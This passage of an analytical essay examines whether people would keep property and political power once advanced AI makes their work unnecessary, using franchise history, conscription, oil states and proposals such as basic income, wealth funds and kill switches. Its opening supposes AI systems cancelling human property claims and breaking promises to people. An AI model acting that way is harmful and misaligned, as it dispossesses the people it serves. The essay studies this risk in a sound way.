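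Real retirees can usually choose their country, leave it if things go badly, and ask their own government for help. People in a world run by AI might not be able to do any of these. Salib and Goldstein's own reasoning also counts against relying on property alone. They argue that humans could not credibly promise never to shut down AI systems, because humans would have to give something up to keep the promise and would get nothing in return. A promise by AI systems to respect the property of people with nothing left to trade would have the same weakness, unless breaking it endangered the AI systems' own property.

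The historical cases fit Salib and Goldstein's worry better than Assadi's and Hanson's confidence, since the groups that kept the most were generally those whose work or cooperation the conquerors needed. But none of those cases tested Hanson's main condition, that robots use the same law among themselves as with people. If AI systems kept their savings in the same banks as people, held the same kinds of shares and settled disputes in the same courts, they would struggle to cancel human claims without casting doubt on their own. If they built separate systems for dealing with one another, they could cancel human claims with far less risk to themselves, much as Georgia took Cherokee land without endangering the deeds of white Georgians.

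## Would people keep political power if their work were not needed?

Governments need money, workers and, in wartime, soldiers. For two centuries they have got most of these from ordinary people. In rich democracies, taxes on wages and purchases provide most public revenue. A general strike can stop the economy, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did the work, their owners paid the taxes and automated forces kept order, people would lose this leverage and would have to rely on their votes and legal rights. The value of their property would also depend on those rights, because a government that could ignore its citizens could change the property rules.

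### Why states came to serve ordinary people

One version of the argument starts with competition between states. Since industrialization, countries that educated their people, allowed them to trade and made use of talent from every class have become richer and stronger than countries that didn't. Rulers therefore had selfish reasons to do much of what their people wanted. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe how industry also helped workers organize, because workers who lived in cities and could read found it easier to strike for political rights. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and because Trammell and Ho include robots, it means roughly the same as advanced AI.)

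Advanced AI would remove these incentives. A government that wanted a bigger economy or a stronger army would gain more from a data center than from a school. Citizens could no longer promise a return on money spent educating them. The government might still give everyone a generous income, but only out of goodwill or habit. Even then, people who owned little when AI arrived could no longer catch up by working, so the existing order might become permanent.

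*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the state to the economy and culture. It starts from the claim that these systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People influence them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI pursues the reward more effectively. The failures then reinforce one another, for example when firms that need no workers use their profits to shape the law and become richer still. Even if no AI ever seizes power, people eventually cannot command resources or affect decisions, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

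The link between taxes and political rights is one of the disputed steps. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil, but *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that the link matters so much. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who saw themselves losing power would organize, and the conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the use of AI. Jedlička thinks this could happen even before advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they expect.

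This is a good objection to the claim that people would steadily lose power, but it is strongest for the early stages, when strikes and protests are still disruptive. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers similar worries by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That describes the law correctly, but the worry is that the law might stop having much effect.

### Did the threat of revolt win the vote?

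In 1831 the British prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that the aim of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that this was his real aim. Unrest preceded each of three reform acts. The first, in 1832, raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. The second, in 1867, raised it from 1.4 to 2.5 million, and the third, in 1884, doubled it.

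Acemoglu and Robinson ask why the rich gave poorer people votes instead of just money. They argue that poorer people wouldn't believe a promise of money, because the rich will pay while there are crowds in the streets but can stop once everyone has gone home. With votes, poorer people can still set taxes in quiet years.

Suppose a poor family earns 20 a year and could get 30 a year through a revolution. In any year the rich can give it at most another 15. The family values each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's. If a revolt is possible in a share q of years, and the rich pay only in those years, the family's average income from a year of unrest onwards, weighted by how much it values each year, is

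20 + 15 × (0.1 + 0.9q)

This reaches 30 only if q is at least 0.63. If revolt is possible in most years, payments are enough to prevent one. If it is possible only occasionally, the rich have to extend the vote, and the family then gets 35 every year.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model therefore implies that a permanently well-organized working class is less likely to win the vote. They apply this to Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. German rulers created a welfare state but kept political control until the country's defeat in 1918.

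Dower, Finkel and colleagues tested this implication in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2017), using an 1864 Russian reform that created elected local assemblies with fixed numbers of seats for peasants. Peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often, as the model predicts. But the model also implies that frequent unrest should raise spending on the poor more in places without assemblies, where the poor have only the threat of unrest to press their demands. Dower and colleagues found the opposite when they measured spending by the spread of rural schools, so the model's explanation may be wrong even though its prediction about seats was right.

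The simpler claim that fear of revolt led to reform has better support. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen 2014) uses revolutions abroad to measure that fear in European countries between 1820 and 1938. One more revolution was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighboring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a voting reform. Countries on the verge of reform might also have been more exposed to foreign revolutions, but unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

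People who took part in violence did not necessarily win the vote for themselves. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots by English farm laborers in 1830 and 1831 and counted those within 10 kilometers of each constituency. In their most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the swing to pro-reform politicians between the elections of those two years. The reform that followed did not give the laborers the vote. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill and found that peaceful campaigning and political self-interest mattered too.

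Women's suffrage is more encouraging for people without economic power. *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), using worldwide data, concludes that poorer men won the vote by threatening revolution, whereas women mostly got it for electoral reasons. A group can evidently gain power without being dangerous if politicians want its votes, but this requires elections that politicians can lose.

Aidt and Jensen's model suggests how advanced AI could weaken the threat of revolt. In it, rulers prefer sharing power to using force if

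cost of repression > yearly loss from democracy ÷ (1 − β)

where β is the value they put on next year's income relative to this year's. If democracy costs each member of the elite 10 a year and β is 0.9, the total loss is worth 100. Rulers would share power if repression cost 120, but not if automated police reduced the cost to 20.

People in democracies already have the vote, but a government can take it away. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Acemoglu and Robinson recount this history, yet they assume that nobody can take the vote away, because voters are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. A ruler can also let everyone keep the vote but control the candidates or the count.

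### Did mass armies make the rich pay?

When armies need millions of soldiers, ordinary people seem to gain a strong claim on the rich. According to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, the top income tax rate in countries that mobilized for the First World War rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920, but rose only modestly in the comparison countries. *The Conscription of Wealth* compares the two groups and concludes that mass mobilization led to much more progressive taxes. Without war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government had a similar effect. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage 2012) reaches the same conclusion about two centuries of inheritance taxes.

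The proposed explanation is that higher taxes on the rich seemed fair when the state was drafting poor men to fight. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich* reports that this argument lost force as memories of the wars faded and new military technology made mass armies less useful.

These findings weaken one part of Acemoglu and Robinson's account. They argue that wider voting rights raised British taxes from 8.1 percent of national product in 1867 to 18.8 percent in 1927, but that period includes the First World War. Their case doesn't depend entirely on taxes, since they also count mass education and labor market reform among the effects.

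Military service has a weaker link to the vote itself. *Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, found that conscription made voting reforms more likely, but only during wars. It found no link between conscription and other aspects of democracy.

Rich countries have already stopped needing most people as soldiers. After the United States ended the draft in 1973, Americans kept their votes, but the top income tax rate fell from 70 percent that year to 28 percent by 1988. The end of the draft was at most one cause of the tax cuts. It is also only a partial test of what would happen if people's work were not needed, because the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

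### States that live on oil

Oil gives governments an income that depends on the work of relatively few people, so oil states are a useful comparison for a state funded by AI profits. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He suggested that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces.

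Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil makes countries less democratic in 2011. Comparing countries cannot show whether Saudi Arabia, for example, would have been a democracy without oil, so they followed individual countries over time, using data that go back as far as 1800. They found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make countries less democratic. If anything, it was associated with slightly more democracy.

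In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil's effect changed over the longer period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. After governments nationalized the industry, oil did make transitions to democracy less likely. This is a reasonable explanation, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence, much of it from neighboring countries. The studies better support the claim that oil helps existing autocrats survive than the claim that it destroys established democracies.

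Norway was already a democracy, with universal suffrage by 1913, when it found its first big oil field in 1969. Its state investment fund now holds about $2 trillion and pays for between a fifth and a quarter of the government's budget. Most of the rest comes from taxes on an economy in which most adults work. Norway therefore shows that voters can share a windfall, but not that they could do so if the state no longer needed their work.

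Alaska comes closer to a test. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and for decades oil paid for most of its general spending. Elections continued, and residents have received a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund since 1982. But most Alaskans still worked, they could move to another state, and federal courts protected their right to vote.

Foreigners make up more than 90% of Qatar's workforce, but they cannot vote and the government can deport them. Citizens share in the country's gas wealth through public jobs, free health care and other benefits. A small group can therefore live well from an economy that others operate, as long as the state supports it. But Qatar's citizens have little political power. The country held its first national legislative election in 2021 and abolished such elections in 2024.

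Even rulers with plenty of oil money have had reason to fear their people. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new social spending. Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict that rulers make such payments while revolt is possible and could stop if it became impossible.

### People who keep their income without working

Trammell and Ho point out that almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose work has low economic value, including the poor, the disabled and especially the elderly. A society could in principle do this forever. Each rich taxpayer helps to fund a legal system that makes the others pay, so they can enforce the payments on one another even if none of them needs the recipients.

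Disabled people are better evidence than pensioners that people can have political power without working, because there are fewer of them and many have never been able to work. But most voters could become disabled or have a disabled relative, and working taxpayers provide much of the money for disability benefits. With advanced AI, nearly everyone would receive benefits, and a small group of owners might have to pay for them. Supporters of redistribution would easily win a fair election, but the owners would have more reason to prevent one.

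British landowners kept political power long after land had lost much of its economic importance. Their share of national income had more than halved by 1860, yet they remained the largest group in the House of Commons until the 1880s. They also dominated the House of Lords, which could block almost any law until 1911. Their power came from having written the rules, held the offices and commanded the army, not from being useful as workers.

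People would also hold every political office when advanced AI arrived, so they could keep power after their work was no longer needed. But British landowners had more than a century to adapt, and many invested in mines, railways and city property. They still lost much of their wealth in the end, mostly through taxes. The top tax on inherited estates was 8 percent in 1894, 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. A family that paid 40 percent at one death and 80 percent at the next kept 12 percent of its estate.

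### How owners can lose without expropriation

British property rights remained secure, and inheritance taxes on this scale were not expropriation in the usual legal sense. Taxation is only one way to reduce what owners receive without taking away their legal title.

Inflation erodes the value of a fixed income. If prices rise by 7 percent a year, a bond's payments lose half their value in about ten years. Even a payment that keeps up with prices can shrink relative to the economy. A basic income of $20,000 is 22 percent of an average income of $90,000. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth with a constant population, it would be 1.6 percent of the average. Recipients could still buy as much of most things, but they could easily be outbid for land, and their political donations would count for much less.

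Dilution can reduce both the value of shareholders' holdings and their voting power. Suppose a company is worth $1 million and has 1,000 shares, each worth $1,000. If its managers sell 1,000 new shares to insiders at $200 each, the company is worth $1.2 million, but each share is worth only $600. The original shareholders still have all their shares, but those shares have lost 40 percent of their value and half their voting power. If the insiders had paid $1,000 per share, the original shares would have kept their value but still lost half their voting power.

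Governments can also change the rules for payments that people have come to rely on. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the state's oil fund, but not the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Similarly, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, and in 1983 Congress voted to gradually raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67.

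In both cases, working voters could punish politicians who went too far, which is probably one reason the losses were limited. If people's votes stopped counting, politicians could use the same legal powers to take away much more.

### Who would control the capital?

Labor taxes cannot pay for redistribution if wages are a tiny part of national income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that after full automation, only policies that reach the ownership or income of capital can substantially reduce inequality. Funding a basic income worth 20 percent of national income from capital taxes alone would require a 50 percent tax on capital income if capital's share of national income were 40 percent, but only a 21 percent tax if its share were 95 percent. In the second case, the rate would be 42 percent if foreigners owned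 half of the capital and the government couldn't tax them. Profits that go abroad are as unavailable to a country's residents as profits that AI systems keep for themselves.

Trammell and Ho classify proposals by how much control people would have over capital, as well as by how much money they would receive. The first two columns of the table follow their classification, and the third adds what each proposal would depend on.

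| Proposal | People's control over capital | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | None | Owners keep giving, and expect one another to |
| Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash | Only through voting | Fair elections, and taxes that owners cannot avoid |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares and pays out the dividends | Through voting, with the state as a shareholder | Fair elections, honest managers and shareholders' rights |
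| Universal basic capital: each person owns shares | Direct ownership, possibly with votes in the company | Courts, company law and protection from dilution |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Ownership plus a way to shut equipment down | Switches that nobody can disable, and owners who can act together |

A wealth fund has an advantage over a basic income if companies move abroad, because shareholders receive dividends wherever a company is based. Universal basic capital also removes the state as a middleman, but people can sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many soon sold theirs for very little. Trammell and Ho mention limiting sales as one way to prevent this.

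The kill switches are meant to replace the strike. Trammell and Ho recognize that the switches could be dangerous in critical infrastructure, and offer them mainly to illustrate how far direct control could go. Like a strike, the threat would work only if many owners acted together, because one person who shut down a few machines would lose income but barely affect the rest of the economy.

Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should not just pay people cash and let them buy shares. They give three possible reasons: people may save too little, widely spread ownership may protect everyone from a powerful few, and the state may be able to manage investments more cheaply. They don't choose a proposal, but warn that fewer options may eventually be politically possible.

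Timing matters because all of these proposals except philanthropy need a government that can make owners of AI comply. A basic income could start late if elections still worked and the state could tax capital. A wealth fund or universal basic capital would have to acquire its shares earlier, while the state could still buy them or require companies to hand some over. Kill switches would have to be installed before people depended on the machines.

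If a government automated its police and army before most other work, citizens could lose the ability to resist while most of them still had jobs. A country would therefore have to settle who controls those forces before automating them, even if paying everyone a share of AI profits could wait.
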